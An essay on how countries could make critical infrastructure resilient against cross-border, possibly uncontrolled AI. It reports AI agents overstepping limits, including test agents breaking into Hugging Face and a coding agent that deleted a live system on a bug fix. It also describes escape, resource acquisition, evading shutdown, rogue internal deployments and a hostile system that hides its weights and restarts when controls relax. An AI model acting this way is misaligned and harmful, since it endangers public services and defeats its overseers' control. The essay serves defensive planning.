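# How countries could withstand highly capable AI that operates across borders

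## What a country would have to withstand, and what resilience means

A country's national systems are the services it cannot do without for long: power, water, health, finance, communications, food supply and government itself. Official documents mostly call them critical infrastructure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses that term for organisations, facilities or systems "of major importance to the functioning of society". Nearly all of these services depend on computers, including those that run physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and substations (operational technology).

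Until recently, anyone who planned to protect those computers was planning for human attackers, such as criminals, spies and foreign armed forces. In July 2026, however, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools over many steps, with little human direction. Governments now have to ask whether power, water and other essential services could resist, contain and recover from an AI system that acts from abroad and may be more capable than any running today, and may be improving itself.

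### Resilience

Bengio, Clare and colleagues define resilience as the ability of a society's systems to resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it and adapt afterwards. Their examples for AI-enabled cyberattacks can be applied to a water utility. The utility resists an attack by asking staff for a second proof of identity at login and by looking for weak points before an attacker does. It absorbs a successful attack by dividing its network so that a break-in to one part does not open the rest (segmentation), and by using backup equipment to keep the water flowing while the infected part is off. It recovers by rebuilding its computers from copies stored offline, where an attacker can't reach them. It adapts by reporting the incident to a body that can pass the lesson on.

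A country can do all this well in one sector and still fail as a whole. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flight delays continued because damaged roads and railways kept airline staff from getting to work.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues judge present measures "uneven and largely untested". Procedures for responding to cyber incidents are fairly mature, but tools for spotting AI-generated content are not. There is little concrete evidence of how most measures perform against AI, and their report's examples come from older emergencies that did not involve it. A utility may therefore have good reason to think that network segmentation slows down ordinary criminals, but no comparable reason to think that it slows down several hundred AI agents working in parallel.

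Funding for resilience is also small. The UK's AI Security Institute awarded grants of up to £4 million in total for safeguarding societal systems, while private investment in generative AI reached $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion pledge may be an exception, though it covers other causes as well as AI resilience.

Expert attention has moved in the same direction. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) made societal resilience a fourth pillar of safety research, alongside risk assessment, development and control, on the grounds that growing misuse and malfunction had shown gaps in prevention. The document's agreement with the International AI Safety Report counts for less than two independent findings would, because it draws on that report and several people worked on both, among them the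 computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the report and sat on the Singapore document's steering committee. Bengio and colleagues also write that existing methods could have prevented many of the recent incidents. The shift towards resilience is therefore weak evidence that prevention has failed, since much of it was never tried.

### Loss of control

Some of the shocks a country might face involve loss of control, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control either extremely costly or impossible. An agent that misbehaves for an hour before its operator stops it does not meet this definition, even if the incident is serious.

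They list three conditions for an AI system to undermine human control: it must have the capabilities to do so, it must have a propensity to use them that way, and people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity. The opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. A country that trains no frontier models has little influence over capabilities or propensities, but it can decide what an AI agent is permitted to do, such as whether it may open a valve.

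Experts disagree widely about how likely any of this is. Some think extinction is plausible, while others find the whole scenario implausible. In February 2026 the same report said that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but at levels too low for loss of control, though that assessment came before the summer's break-ins.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) uses nearly the same definition and notes that the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and China's AI safety governance framework all now address the risk. It also points out that emergency planning is difficult because loss of control is fully observable only afterwards, when nobody can reliably contain the system or shut it down. A government that waits for confirmation will therefore act too late.

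### Three ways across a border

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues call AI a technology that "does not respect borders". It can cross them in quite different ways, and a defence that works against one may do nothing against another.

**An agent in one country acts on computers in another.** Only network traffic crosses the border; the model stays where it was. The agent may break in, or the victim may have let it in by subscribing to a foreign AI service and giving it access to internal systems. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) treats the invited agent as the more immediate danger, because existing agents are already capable of overstepping their tasks inside an institution. Its example is a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business. In December 2025, the agent was given a routine bug fix, chose to delete and rebuild the live system, and caused a 13-hour outage.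 The target controls most of the defences: promptly installing software updates that close security flaws, dividing its network into separate segments, and granting only narrow permissions. Whoever runs the agent abroad can also shut it off, if the target can identify and reach them.

**Copies run on computers abroad.** A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the file and enough compute (the specialised chips and data centres that AI needs) can run it. Stopping the original does not stop its copies. A country therefore needs developers who guard their weights, cloud companies that check who their customers are, and a way to get every copy deleted wherever it runs. Developers cannot guard the weights of open-weight models, which anyone can download, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues estimate that these models are only 3 to 12 months behind the frontier.

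**A person or state abroad directs the AI.** The system does what its user wants, so measures against disobedient AI don't help. Countries can instead use older tools of security policy, such as attribution (establishing who or what caused an incident), prosecution, sanctions and the threat of retaliation. A developer can also block the user's account, as Anthropic did in September 2025 when it caught an attempt to automate cyberattacks with its Claude models. This doesn't work if attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers.

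In the first hours the victim will probably not know which of the three it is facing. Patches and segmentation help in all three cases. Nearly every other response depends on knowing which it is, which may take weeks to find out, and there is no one to threaten with retaliation if no human gave the order.

### Two meanings of self-improvement

People who worry about AI that improves itself usually mean that a developer's AI speeds up research inside the company. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues describe such internal use as pervasive in 2026, both for building new models and for checking their safety, and warn that even basic measures of its extent are missing. Stronger models would arrive in quicker succession, leaving a utility abroad less time to patch its systems.

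The other meaning is that a system outside anyone's control improves itself. This takes far more compute than surviving does. A large model can run on one server or a handful, with enough chips to hold its weights and produce its outputs. To produce a better successor, it has to train and test many variants, discard most of them, and then do a large training run using whatever worked. Developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres because they expect computing power to remain important. An escaped system would have to rent or steal the computing power it needed, and a customer who suddenly wants thousands of advanced chips is much easier to notice than one who wants eight.

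The barrier has two weak spots. First, a growing part of recent progress comes from techniques that developers apply after the main training, such as refining a model for one kind of task or letting it compute for longer before it answers, and some of these need little enough compute for an escaped system to use. Second, an uncontrolled system does not have to escape. It could operate inside a frontier developer, where the chips are already available. The *Progress Report* (2026) from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes "rogue deployments", sets of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one; its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A minimal deployment is far smaller than a secret research programme,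 though, and a programme that used much compute would compete for it with the company's paying work.

### The steps a harmful incident needs

To do lasting harm, an AI agent would have to escape its developer's computers, obtain compute and money, keep running when people try to stop it, do damage, and resist removal. Much of this sequence falls under "autonomous replication and adaptation", a term METR introduced in 2023 for the abilities an agent needs to acquire resources, evade shutdown and cope with new challenges (METR, 2024).

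Each step gives someone a chance to defend. Developers can secure their models' weights and monitor their agents. Cloud companies and banks can require proof of identity. Bengio, Clare and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI models could not yet reliably pass such checks. Network operators can look for machines that keep coming back after a clean-up, and utilities can keep an intruder in the office network from reaching the pumps.

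The last step requires distinguishing containment, which stops a system from spreading or acting, from removal, which deletes every working copy so that containment can safely end. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) warns that containment may prevent the worst outcomes for a while without ending the agent's efforts. It therefore matches the response to the type of agent. A "nuisance" agent resists shutdown but lacks the means to make containment difficult, while a deeply entrenched one prepares countermeasures and may control money or physical assets.

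To use invented numbers, an agent with a 50% chance of succeeding at each of the five steps would get through all of them about 3% of the time (0.5⁵), if the steps were independent. Over 100 separate attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to about 96%. Assuming independence also understates the agent's chances, since an agent good at breaking into computers has an advantage at nearly every step.

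Not every incident requires the whole chain. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did their damage while they were still being tested. Open-weight models are already outside their developers' computers, and an agent that works for a state can easily get money.

### An example: the water utility in country C

Suppose a company in country A develops a model. A copy ends up on servers in country B that someone has rented from a cloud company under a false name. From there, the model gets into the network of a water utility in country C and disrupts its pump controls. The staff switch to manual operation, which works for a few days if enough of them still know how to do it.

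The utility sees pumps malfunctioning but has no particular reason to suspect AI. The cloud company sees a customer who uses a lot of computing power, like many others. The developer in A sees nothing, because a copy on someone else's servers sends no data back to it. Bollinger and colleagues say that the companies able to see the most telling traces, cloud providers and sellers of access to models, are not the ones now watching for AI risks. They propose monitoring traffic to the few providers that run frontier models for others, which they rate as the most reliable place to detect an agent. This would catch an agent that uses a model hosted by such a provider. The copy in this example runs its own model, so this monitoring would miss it, and they concede that outside observers will see less as agents move onto local machines.

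**Who has legal authority?** *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* lists the powers a state should have ready: to order AI systems shut down across sectors, to segment networks, and to control how compute is allocated in an emergency. C can have all of these powers and still be unable to command a company in B. B's government can command the company, but B has suffered no damage, and its government will want evidence, most of which is in C. A's government has authority over the developer, which may hold the only records of how the copy got out. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, found a similar problem on a smaller scale in ordinary business use, where existing law assigns duties to particular roles and sectors that do not match an agent's whole chain of actions, and where another party may control the logs an overseer needs.

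The cloud company in B can switch off the copy, probably within minutes of learning which customer to look at, but the developer cannot. C can disconnect the utility, which protects the pumps but leaves the copy running, so it could attack another utility or move to a country D.

Jenkins and colleagues hold that effective oversight requires the power to intervene, knowledge of what is happening, the authority to act and a procedure to follow. They had a single responsible person or organisation in mind. Here C knows about the harm, a company in B has the power to intervene, B's government has the authority, and there is no procedure unless somebody agreed on one beforehand. Small changes to the story can greatly change who holds what. If the agent had been using the developer's own service, A could have seen and stopped it. If B's government had sent the agent, the attacker would have the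 only authority over the servers.

### Three views and six questions

People who take this danger seriously disagree about what to do first. Some would start by hardening software and infrastructure, because fewer flaws and better-divided networks help against any attacker, human or not. Others would start by planning the emergency response, because some attack will get through and the cloud company in B needs to know in advance whose call to act on. A third group would start by trying to prevent such AI from arising, because they doubt that any defence or plan would hold against a system much more capable than the people running it.

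They part on six questions:

1. Can AI agents survive and spread outside their developer's computers, or do they still depend on someone who can cut them off?
2. Does AI help attackers or defenders more, when both can use it?
3. Would governments notice an incident in time, and would the companies that noticed first tell them?
4. Could anyone shut such a system down, and what else would stop working along with it?
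5. Would states act together when the developer, the servers and the damage are in different countries?
6. Do defences that hold against one generation of AI still hold if the AI keeps improving?

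## The case for hardening software and infrastructure first

The first of the three views is that countries should harden their software and infrastructure first, because nobody can be sure of stopping every threat at its source. Even if every frontier developer in country A behaved perfectly, the water utility in country C would still have to cope with open-weight models, foreign intelligence services that run their own AI, and ordinary criminals. But C can protect its own software, networks and pumps, and it can start before anyone agrees on how dangerous AI is.

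Hardening also works when nobody knows who is behind an attack. Jackson (2026) makes the same point about most resilience measures in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper from the research organisation RAND. The money is still well spent if AI proves less dangerous than people fear, because ransomware gangs, storms and faulty software updates disrupt utilities anyway.

Jackson also gives a reason to expect some incidents however good prevention is. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and depend closely on each other. Two small failures can combine in a way no designer foresaw, and the trouble spreads before the operators understand it. AI agents make this worse because they act quickly and companies are connecting them to systems already prone to such accidents. On Perrow's account, spare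 capacity and the ability to cut off a failing part help, but an extra alarm may not help much.

### Slow change or fast change

People with very different expectations about AI support this policy. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take the more relaxed view. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to transform the economy about as gradually as electricity did. In slides for a talk with the same title, Narayanan gives the timescale as "over decades".

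Narayanan and Kapoor argue for hardening because an AI model lacks the information needed to identify misuse. A request for a persuasive email, for example, doesn't include information about whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster. Training the model to refuse will therefore either block honest users or fail to stop determined attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences belong where the harm would occur: in email filters, browsers, operating systems and staff training. They expect the same defences to protect against an AI that acts against its developer's or user's intent. They call a catastrophe caused by such an AI a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the risk is above zero, and that research could help to find out.

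Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four groups and describe three as "no regret", or worth having whatever AI turns out to be. One protects institutions such as the free press. Another builds capacity, such as technical expertise in government. The third contains direct defences, such as early warning systems, incentives for software makers to use AI defensively, and the hardening of water utilities. They disagree with people who fear superintelligence only about the fourth group, which includes releasing open models, and they concede that these policies might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course.

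They reject nonproliferation, the attempt to limit who can obtain powerful AI. They argue that the knowledge needed to build it is already widespread and that training keeps getting cheaper. If many services came to depend on a few permitted models, a flaw in one model would affect all of them. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) warns that a single breakthrough in cheap training could defeat a nonproliferation regime, and that the damage would be worse if nobody had invested in resilience in the meantime.

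Kapoor and Narayanan also clarify in the 2026 essay that their argument about misuse never depended on slow adoption. An attacker can start using AI at once, while a company has to reorganise its work before it profits. In their view, misuse depends on whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more. This is fair, but slow adoption is still a difficulty for their view because some defenders, such as water utilities, are slow to adopt technology. If attackers get new tools this month and a utility gets them in five years, slow diffusion makes the danger worse. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this. They don't expect a smooth transition, and they name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as being at real risk.

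Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, takes seriously the possibility that superintelligent AI kills everyone or permanently takes power away from humanity. In response, he proposes "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", or *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025). He argues that society should keep developing technology, but focus on technologies that improve the ability to defend, and avoid concentrating control over them.

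*My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) tests the idea against AI 2027, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years and, in one branch, kills everyone. Buterin grants that many of his countermeasures look unrealistic on a short timeline in today's world, but points out that people in the scenario can expect cures for cancer and ageing, and even mind uploading, by 2029. He asks why people with such technology would still have 2025's defences, and works through what happens if both sides get AI's powers instead of one.

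Buterin's reply is a good objection to any scenario in which the attacker improves and the defenders don't, but it requires defenders to have capable AI that isn't cooperating with the attacker. In AI 2027, the best AI systems end up cooperating with each other, and they would be the ones designing the defences. They could leave out any defence that stood in their way, or build it badly. Having many AI companies wouldn't guarantee independent defenders if they all trained their models in similar ways on similar data.

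The other limit is that a small lead can become a very large one, as Buterin himself explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. If two sides grow exponentially at the same rate, a side that starts 10% ahead stays 10% ahead. If growth is faster than exponential, the gap widens. For example, if each side grew at a rate proportional to the square of its capability, the leader would have grown a hundredfold by the time the other side had grown tenfold. A side that started 10% ahead would then be 11 times as capable. Defenders who start slightly behind could therefore become unable to protect themselves, unless some defences hold however capable the attacker is.

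Buterin would fall back on a form of prevention in such a case. Bitcoinist, a cryptocurrency news site, quotes him as proposing a worldwide "soft pause" on industrial-scale hardware if rules on legal liability prove too weak. The most powerful AI chips would then need weekly signatures from several international bodies to keep running. He envisions cutting the world's computing capacity by 90–99% for a year or two.

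The two camps agree on what to do at the water utility, but on little else. One can accept this part of Narayanan and Kapoor's policy without accepting their forecast. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, rejects their premise but allows that their conclusions may be right, on the grounds that defenders must not slow down while their adversaries speed up.

### Military AI agents

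Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission for a country worried about attacks on its water supply. Dubber and Lazar (2025) address military AI in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*. They consider an AI agent that a state builds to plan and carry out cyber operations without human direction, and then loses control of.

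They give two reasons why states would build such agents and aim them at electricity, fuel and water. Threatening these services is a powerful way to coerce another country. An agent could also serve as a "cyber dead hand" that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys the government or cuts it off. This would appeal to smaller powers that can't afford nuclear weapons. Fear of falling behind would push states to deploy agents before testing them properly. Once copies had spread across networks in many countries, defenders would have to find every one.

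Dubber and Lazar make an argument and report no experiments. In 2025 they found no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind, and they thought such an agent would be weakest at deciding for itself what to do inside a target. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 suggests that agents have improved at this, although the agents involved were not military. Dubber and Lazar answer the objection that autonomous agents would be too brittle to matter by pointing to WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms from 2017. Each was only a few hundred kilobytes and couldn't adapt, but together they caused more than $14 billion in damage.

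They doubt that a ban would work. Offensive cyber tools are cheap and easy to deny, and verification is difficult because a state that shows inspectors its methods can no longer use them. They add that a ban might make defenders complacent, though this is conjecture. They still want states to keep such agents away from proxy groups, and they want researchers to think carefully before publishing dangerous models. But they expect these steps to fail sometimes, so they also ask for better detection, tools that can disable an agent, and infrastructure that can run without computers.

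### Seven measures at one water utility

Suppose the utility in country C serves 200,000 people. It has an office network for email and billing, and a control network that runs the pumps and adds chlorine. The company that supplied the pump controllers maintains them over a remote link.

**Finding and fixing flaws with AI.** A testing program called a fuzzer feeds software huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. AI helps mostly with the later steps. A model can trace the cause, judge whether an attacker could exploit the flaw, and write a patch. Automated tests then check that the flaw is gone and that everything else still works, and a human maintainer approves the change. Fuzzers have for years found flaws at a scale no human could match. Kapoor and Narayanan observe that defenders benefited from fuzzers even though anyone could download them, partly because defenders have deeper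 access to their own systems.

Once a patch is written, getting it installed is slow. The supplier has to test it on its controllers, and the utility has to find a time when it can stop a pump. Some controllers are so old that their supplier no longer issues patches. Meanwhile, attackers can learn from a published patch where the flaw was, so a faster supply of patches can leave a utility worse off if it is slow to install them.

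**Rewriting old code.** Much control software is written in C or C++, which leave the programmer to keep track of memory. If a program reserves room for 200 characters and then writes 300, the extra ones overwrite whatever is stored next to them, and an attacker can sometimes use this to take over the program. Rewriting the software in a language such as Rust would prevent most of these errors, because either the compiler rejects the faulty code or the program stops before it overwrites anything. The gain could be large, since Microsoft and Google have each traced about 70% of the serious flaws in some of their largest products to memory errors. Rewriting would not stop an attacker who has stolen a password, or one who sends commands to a controller that doesn't check who sent them. It can also introduce new mistakes, so it makes sense to start with the parts that handle data from outside.

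**Formal verification** proves that a program does what it must for every possible input, whereas testing tries only some inputs. Someone first writes down the requirement in mathematical language, for example that the chlorine pump never delivers more than a fixed dose per litre, whatever commands arrive. People or software then construct a proof that the program meets this specification, and a small checking program confirms each step. This has been slow: the proofs for seL4, the core of a small operating system, took about 20 person-years for some 8,700 lines of code, and a mainstream operating system has tens of millions of lines.

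AI could greatly reduce the work of writing proofs, and its trustworthiness matters less here because the checker rejects a false proof whoever wrote it. This partly answers the worry that AI systems might sabotage the defences they design. But a proof still assumes that the hardware works and, unless someone has verified the compiler too, that the compiler translates the program correctly. It also doesn't show that the specification is what the utility needed. If the program calculates the dose from a flow sensor and an intruder falsifies the sensor's readings, the program will poison the water while meeting its specification.

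**Segmentation.** Dubber and Lazar want the parts of a network separated physically as well as by software, with strict controls on the traffic between them. At the utility, the first boundary to build is between the office and the pumps. Staff list every connection that crosses it, remove those without a good reason, and set the equipment at the boundary to block everything else. An agent that gets in through a billing clerk's email can then reach little beyond the billing system. The measure fails if the agent gets in through an approved connection, such as the supplier's remote link.

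**Cutting operational technology off from outside networks** is the most extreme form of segmentation. In May 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, with the FBI, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy, advised operators to take operational technology off the public internet, separate it from office networks, secure any remaining remote access, and practise running their plants by hand.

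A utility that still wants to see its readings from the office can install a one-way link, in which a transmitter on the control side sends data to a receiver on the office side and no hardware can send anything back. The supplier's engineers then have to travel to the site, and every patch arrives on a laptop or memory stick, which can also carry malware. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, reached Iranian centrifuge controls that had no internet connection. A cheaper option is to stay connected in normal times and rehearse disconnecting, but this helps only if someone notices the attack first.

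**Manual and analogue fallback.** This approach assumes that an intruder already controls the utility's computers. Dubber and Lazar propose that people on site be able to take back control of water and energy systems, with paper copies of critical records and ways of signalling that need no network. They say explicitly that they don't want a general return to manual operation. Some of the best protection is mechanical. A relief valve opens at a set pressure whatever the software commands, and a hacker can't make a chlorine pump deliver a dangerous dose if the pump is too small to do so.

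Staffing is the expensive part, because the utility needs enough trained operators to cover nights and weekends for as long as the computers are down. Jackson acknowledges that a fallback costs money to keep alongside automation and runs less efficiently when used. He worries about utilities that redesign their systems around AI so thoroughly that they may have no manual mode left.

The utility's offline backups have to include controller settings as well as software and records. They also have to go back several generations, because an intruder who waited for six months will be in every copy from those six months. In case none of its copies is clean, the utility also needs original installation files from its suppliers. Staff then practise by wiping a set of spare machines, rebuilding the control system from the copies, and timing themselves. The first rehearsal will probably turn up a missing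 password or licence key, which is better to discover before an attack. Rebuilding doesn't repair a burnt-out pump, and if the utility reconnects before it has closed the original flaw, the intruder can come straight back.

The costs and times below are rough judgements for a medium-sized utility, and real ones will vary a lot.

| Measure | Main cost | Time needed | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
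| AI flaw-finding and patching | Testing, and stopping equipment to install patches | Hours or days to write a patch, weeks or months to install it | Software makers, then the utility |
| Rewriting old code | Programmers, and testing the new version | Years | Software and equipment makers |
| Formal verification | Specialists, for small critical components | Months to years | Makers of core components |
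| Segmentation | Surveying the network, new equipment, less convenience | Months to a few years | The utility |
| Cutting off operational technology | Site visits in place of remote maintenance | Days to cut a link, months to change working habits | The utility and its suppliers |
| Manual and analogue fallback | Staff, drills, mechanical parts | Months to train people, years to refit a plant | The utility, with its regulator |
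| Backups and rehearsals | Spare machines and staff time | Weeks for first copies, months for a full rehearsal | The utility and its suppliers |

A utility with little money should probably start at the bottom of this list. It can remove an unnecessary internet connection, store backups offline and practise a day of manual operation itself, and these steps help against flaws that nobody has found yet. Better code has to come from suppliers, but each may serve hundreds of utilities, so a single improvement eventually reaches all of them.

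People who expect fast change should worry about the same rows. AI may soon shorten the work of writing patches, translating code and constructing proofs, but it does much less to shorten the time an operator needs to learn a plant or a crew needs to replace valves at forty pumping stations. If Buterin is right that AI will speed up defence as well as attack, the physical work becomes the bottleneck, which is a reason to start it early.

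### An advantage for countries that do not lead in AI

Jackson gives governments a more self-interested reason to pay. He describes competition over AI as five races: to develop the most advanced AI, to adopt it across the economy, to dominate the world market for it, to use it for military power, and to avoid a decline in safety standards that ends in disaster. Most national strategies concentrate on speed. Jackson finds that the American and Chinese plans both include measures against AI risk, but that neither treats managing risk well as a way to get ahead of other countries.

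He argues that it can be one, because a country keeps the benefit from AI minus the cost of accidents, misuse and disruption. He sketches four futures, from one in which AI incidents are small and local to one in which they cost far more than AI brings in. For the two in the middle, he imagines a country that gets advanced AI later than the leader but has 5% lower costs from incidents. In both, that country eventually overtakes the leader.

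Resilience becomes a strategic advantage in Jackson's sense only if losses from AI incidents cancel out most of AI's benefits. Suppose, for illustration, that AI brings a leading country 100 units of benefit a year and incidents cause 90 units of losses, for a net gain of 10. A second country starts three years later with the same benefits but 5% lower losses, so it gains 14.5 a year. Its total net gain catches up with the leader's a little under ten years after the leader started. If incidents instead cause the leader 102 units of losses, the leader loses 2 a year while the second country gains 3.1. But if the leader's losses are only 10 units, the second country gains just half a unit more each year and needs more than five centuries to catch up.

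The 5% is an illustration, not an estimate, and Jackson keeps costs constant for simplicity. A leading country could also use its head start to build its own resilience. Jackson sets aside extreme futures, including human extinction, and says his paper is not an argument against prevention. Still, his argument fits a country like C fairly well. C has no frontier developer to regulate and no development costs to recover, and incidents that begin abroad may hit it whether or not it benefits from AI. Hardening is one of the few parts of AI policy that it can carry out on its own territory.

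### Who pays, and who does the work

The obvious objection is that most of this advice is old and utilities haven't followed it. Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that segmentation, layered defences and analogue backup have long been in security guidance, and they blame the lack of progress on cost, complexity and misplaced confidence in existing safeguards. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) also puts the worldwide shortage of security workers at close to four million, and a small utility or rural hospital is unlikely to outbid a bank for them.

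Utilities also have a reason to hold back even when they have the money. Jackson recalls a problem that researchers described after the attacks of September 11, 2001. A firm that protects itself can still be harmed through a connected firm that didn't, so each has less reason to invest until the others do. Hardening a utility also partly benefits its neighbours, who won't help pay for it.

If part of the benefit goes to everyone, the public should pay part of the cost through a *subsidy*. Grants work well for things a utility buys once, such as a one-way link or spare machines. They are less suited to drills and trained operators, which need money every year and which a utility may well drop when the grant ends.

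*Shared services* make better use of scarce security analysts. Keeping one analyst on duty at all hours takes about five employees, so fifty utilities acting separately would need 250. A joint centre with four analysts on duty at any time could watch all fifty with a staff of 20, and AI tools like those Lazer and colleagues survey could sort the routine alerts. But the fifty utilities would then share one weakness. Jackson cites the CrowdStrike incident, in which one security company's error disrupted its customers around the world. A shared centre should therefore be able to watch each control network without having permission to change it, and each utility should be able to run without the centre.

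*Liability* would shift the cost of harm to whoever can best prevent it. That should often be the software maker, since a small public utility that loses in court would just pass the cost on to customers through their water bills. Insurers could add to the pressure by charging careless firms more. But they need data on past losses to set prices, and Jackson expects them to struggle with AI for the same reason they struggled with terrorism after 2001, when there was concern that they would stop covering it altogether.

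*Binding standards* most directly address the problem of firms waiting for each other. Dubber and Lazar think that "the time for advisory frameworks has passed". Narayanan and Kapoor, who are wary of restricting AI developers, point to a long record of safety rules in mining, meatpacking and aviation that ended races to cut corners by making companies bear the costs. Such rules have been harder to impose on water systems. In March 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems, but it withdrew the instruction that October after several states and two industry associations sued. Standards also need funding, because a utility that can't afford to segment its network may describe the segmentation in a document without carrying it out.

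These replies are compatible, and a sensible programme would probably use all four: standards for a short list of basic measures, grants for utilities that can't meet them, shared staff, and liability for suppliers. The harder problem is getting a government to do it. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that restricting a handful of AI companies takes one decision by the executive, whereas resilience requires a legislature to vote funds, agencies to cooperate and thousands of local bodies to act. They consider the US federal government poor at this kind of work. Even a well-run programme would take years to reach the last small utility, so C also needs a plan for when an unprepared one fails.

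## The case for planning the emergency response first

When a defence fails, a government's options in the first hours depend on whether it has already settled which officials can order a shutdown, whom they should call at a foreign cloud company, and what evidence that company will accept. These arrangements are mostly inexpensive, but they are hard to improvise because most of them require other people's agreement.

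Delay matters because the problem can grow. In the water utility example, suppose the copy on servers in country B starts further copies and their number doubles every six hours (an invented rate). If C's government reaches the right person in B within six hours, there are two copies to switch off. If it spends two days finding out whom to call, there are 256. By then they may be running at several cloud companies in several countries, and C would have to call each company separately.

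### From the first alarm to reconnection

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University describes the usual order of work: detection, verification, containment, removal and recovery. This order closely follows the one that the US standards agency NIST recommends for ordinary computer break-ins.

*Detection* falls to whoever sees something odd, here the utility's engineers and perhaps the cloud company. Both need logs that go back far enough. They also need to know of one office that takes such reports, since neither report looks very alarming alone. Gruetzemacher thinks developers are best placed to notice trouble early. He expects nobody else could stop a hostile system while the incident is still small, unless governments regulate much more.

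*Verification* is work for a technical team, probably at the national cyber agency. The team has to establish whether an AI is responsible, which model it is, and whether anyone still controls it. It needs a legal right to the records of developers and cloud companies, and a way to get them overnight. The utility also has to preserve evidence, because an engineer who wipes a computer to get the pumps running may destroy the only trace of where the intruder came from. The government should decide in advance how sure it has to be before each kind of action, because suspending one cloud account by mistake does little harm, but wrongly cutting off a whole region's network could do more damage than the agent.

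Private companies do most of the work of *containment*. The cloud company suspends the account, network operators block traffic, and the utility disconnects its pumps. The government coordinates them and, where it has the power, gives orders. Companies will act faster if a law or contract protects them from lawsuits over honest mistakes, and if they have tested the off switch. The RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warns that firewalls and malware detection may not be enough, and that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger.

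*Removal* means searching for every remaining copy of the agent. Cloud companies and the owners of infected machines search, and the developer gives them a way to recognise the agent's weights. An exact copy of the file is easy to recognise, but one that a person or the agent itself has altered is harder. The searchers also need the right to inspect other people's computers and an agreed test for when the search is over.

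*Recovery* starts with rebuilding the utility's computers, but a national incident also requires someone to decide the order in which services return. For example, electricity has to come back before the pumps that run on it. It helps to agree on this order before an incident, since every sector will want its services restored first. Gruetzemacher would also judge a recovery by the kind of government that emerges from it, so he would consider an emergency authority a failure if it restored electricity but then kept its special powers.

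### Why removal has to come before reconnection

Containment is expensive for everyone it affects, so pressure to end it starts almost at once. A utility will want its remote maintenance back, and a cloud company will want to reopen its servers. If nothing has happened for a week, they will say the danger is over.

But a week without incidents may only show that containment is working. Suppose the authorities have stopped all 256 copies except one, which is inactive on a machine nobody has checked. If they lift the restrictions and that copy restarts, there will be 256 copies again two days later. By then people will already have been through one shutdown and will be less willing to accept another. The AI system may also have learned how the authorities respond.

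Gruetzemacher describes a hypothetical hostile system that prepares for an emergency response by hiding its weights across many consumer devices, together with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the system when governments relax their controls. The hidden copy would run very slowly. Even without such preparation, a disabled agent may come back when someone restores the computers it was running on, so he suggests that machines restart in a limited "safe mode" and stay in it until specialists have checked them.

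Gruetzemacher also considers two tools that Michael Vermeer of RAND proposed in 2025: an AI built to hunt down the rogue system, and "digital vermin", programs that multiply quickly and compete with it for computing power. Vermeer meant them for containment, but Gruetzemacher thinks they suit removal better, because they don't immediately cut off anything the rogue system needs. Nobody has shown that either would work, and the hunting AI would probably need as much freedom as the rogue system, so the authorities might end up with two systems they can't control. The only sure method is to leave the restrictions in place or replace the affected hardware. Gruetzemacher doubts that any country would do this short of a near-existential disaster.

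### Gruetzemacher's framework

Following the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, Gruetzemacher first separates incidents where regaining control is *extremely costly* from those where it is *impossible*. In the first case, a government needs a plan for containment, removal and recovery. In the second, no such plan can help, and engineers would have to change the surrounding systems beforehand so that regaining control would be extremely costly rather than impossible.

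They would do this with physical and mathematical limits that an AI can't get round however intelligent it is. For example, robots could contain hardware that stops them unless people regularly renew a cryptographic permission. Power stations could have a manual cut-off that no software can bypass, and could require two people on site for a restart. Gruetzemacher says experts would have to refine these examples and compile an exhaustive list of such limits. He doesn't know which organisation could manage it.

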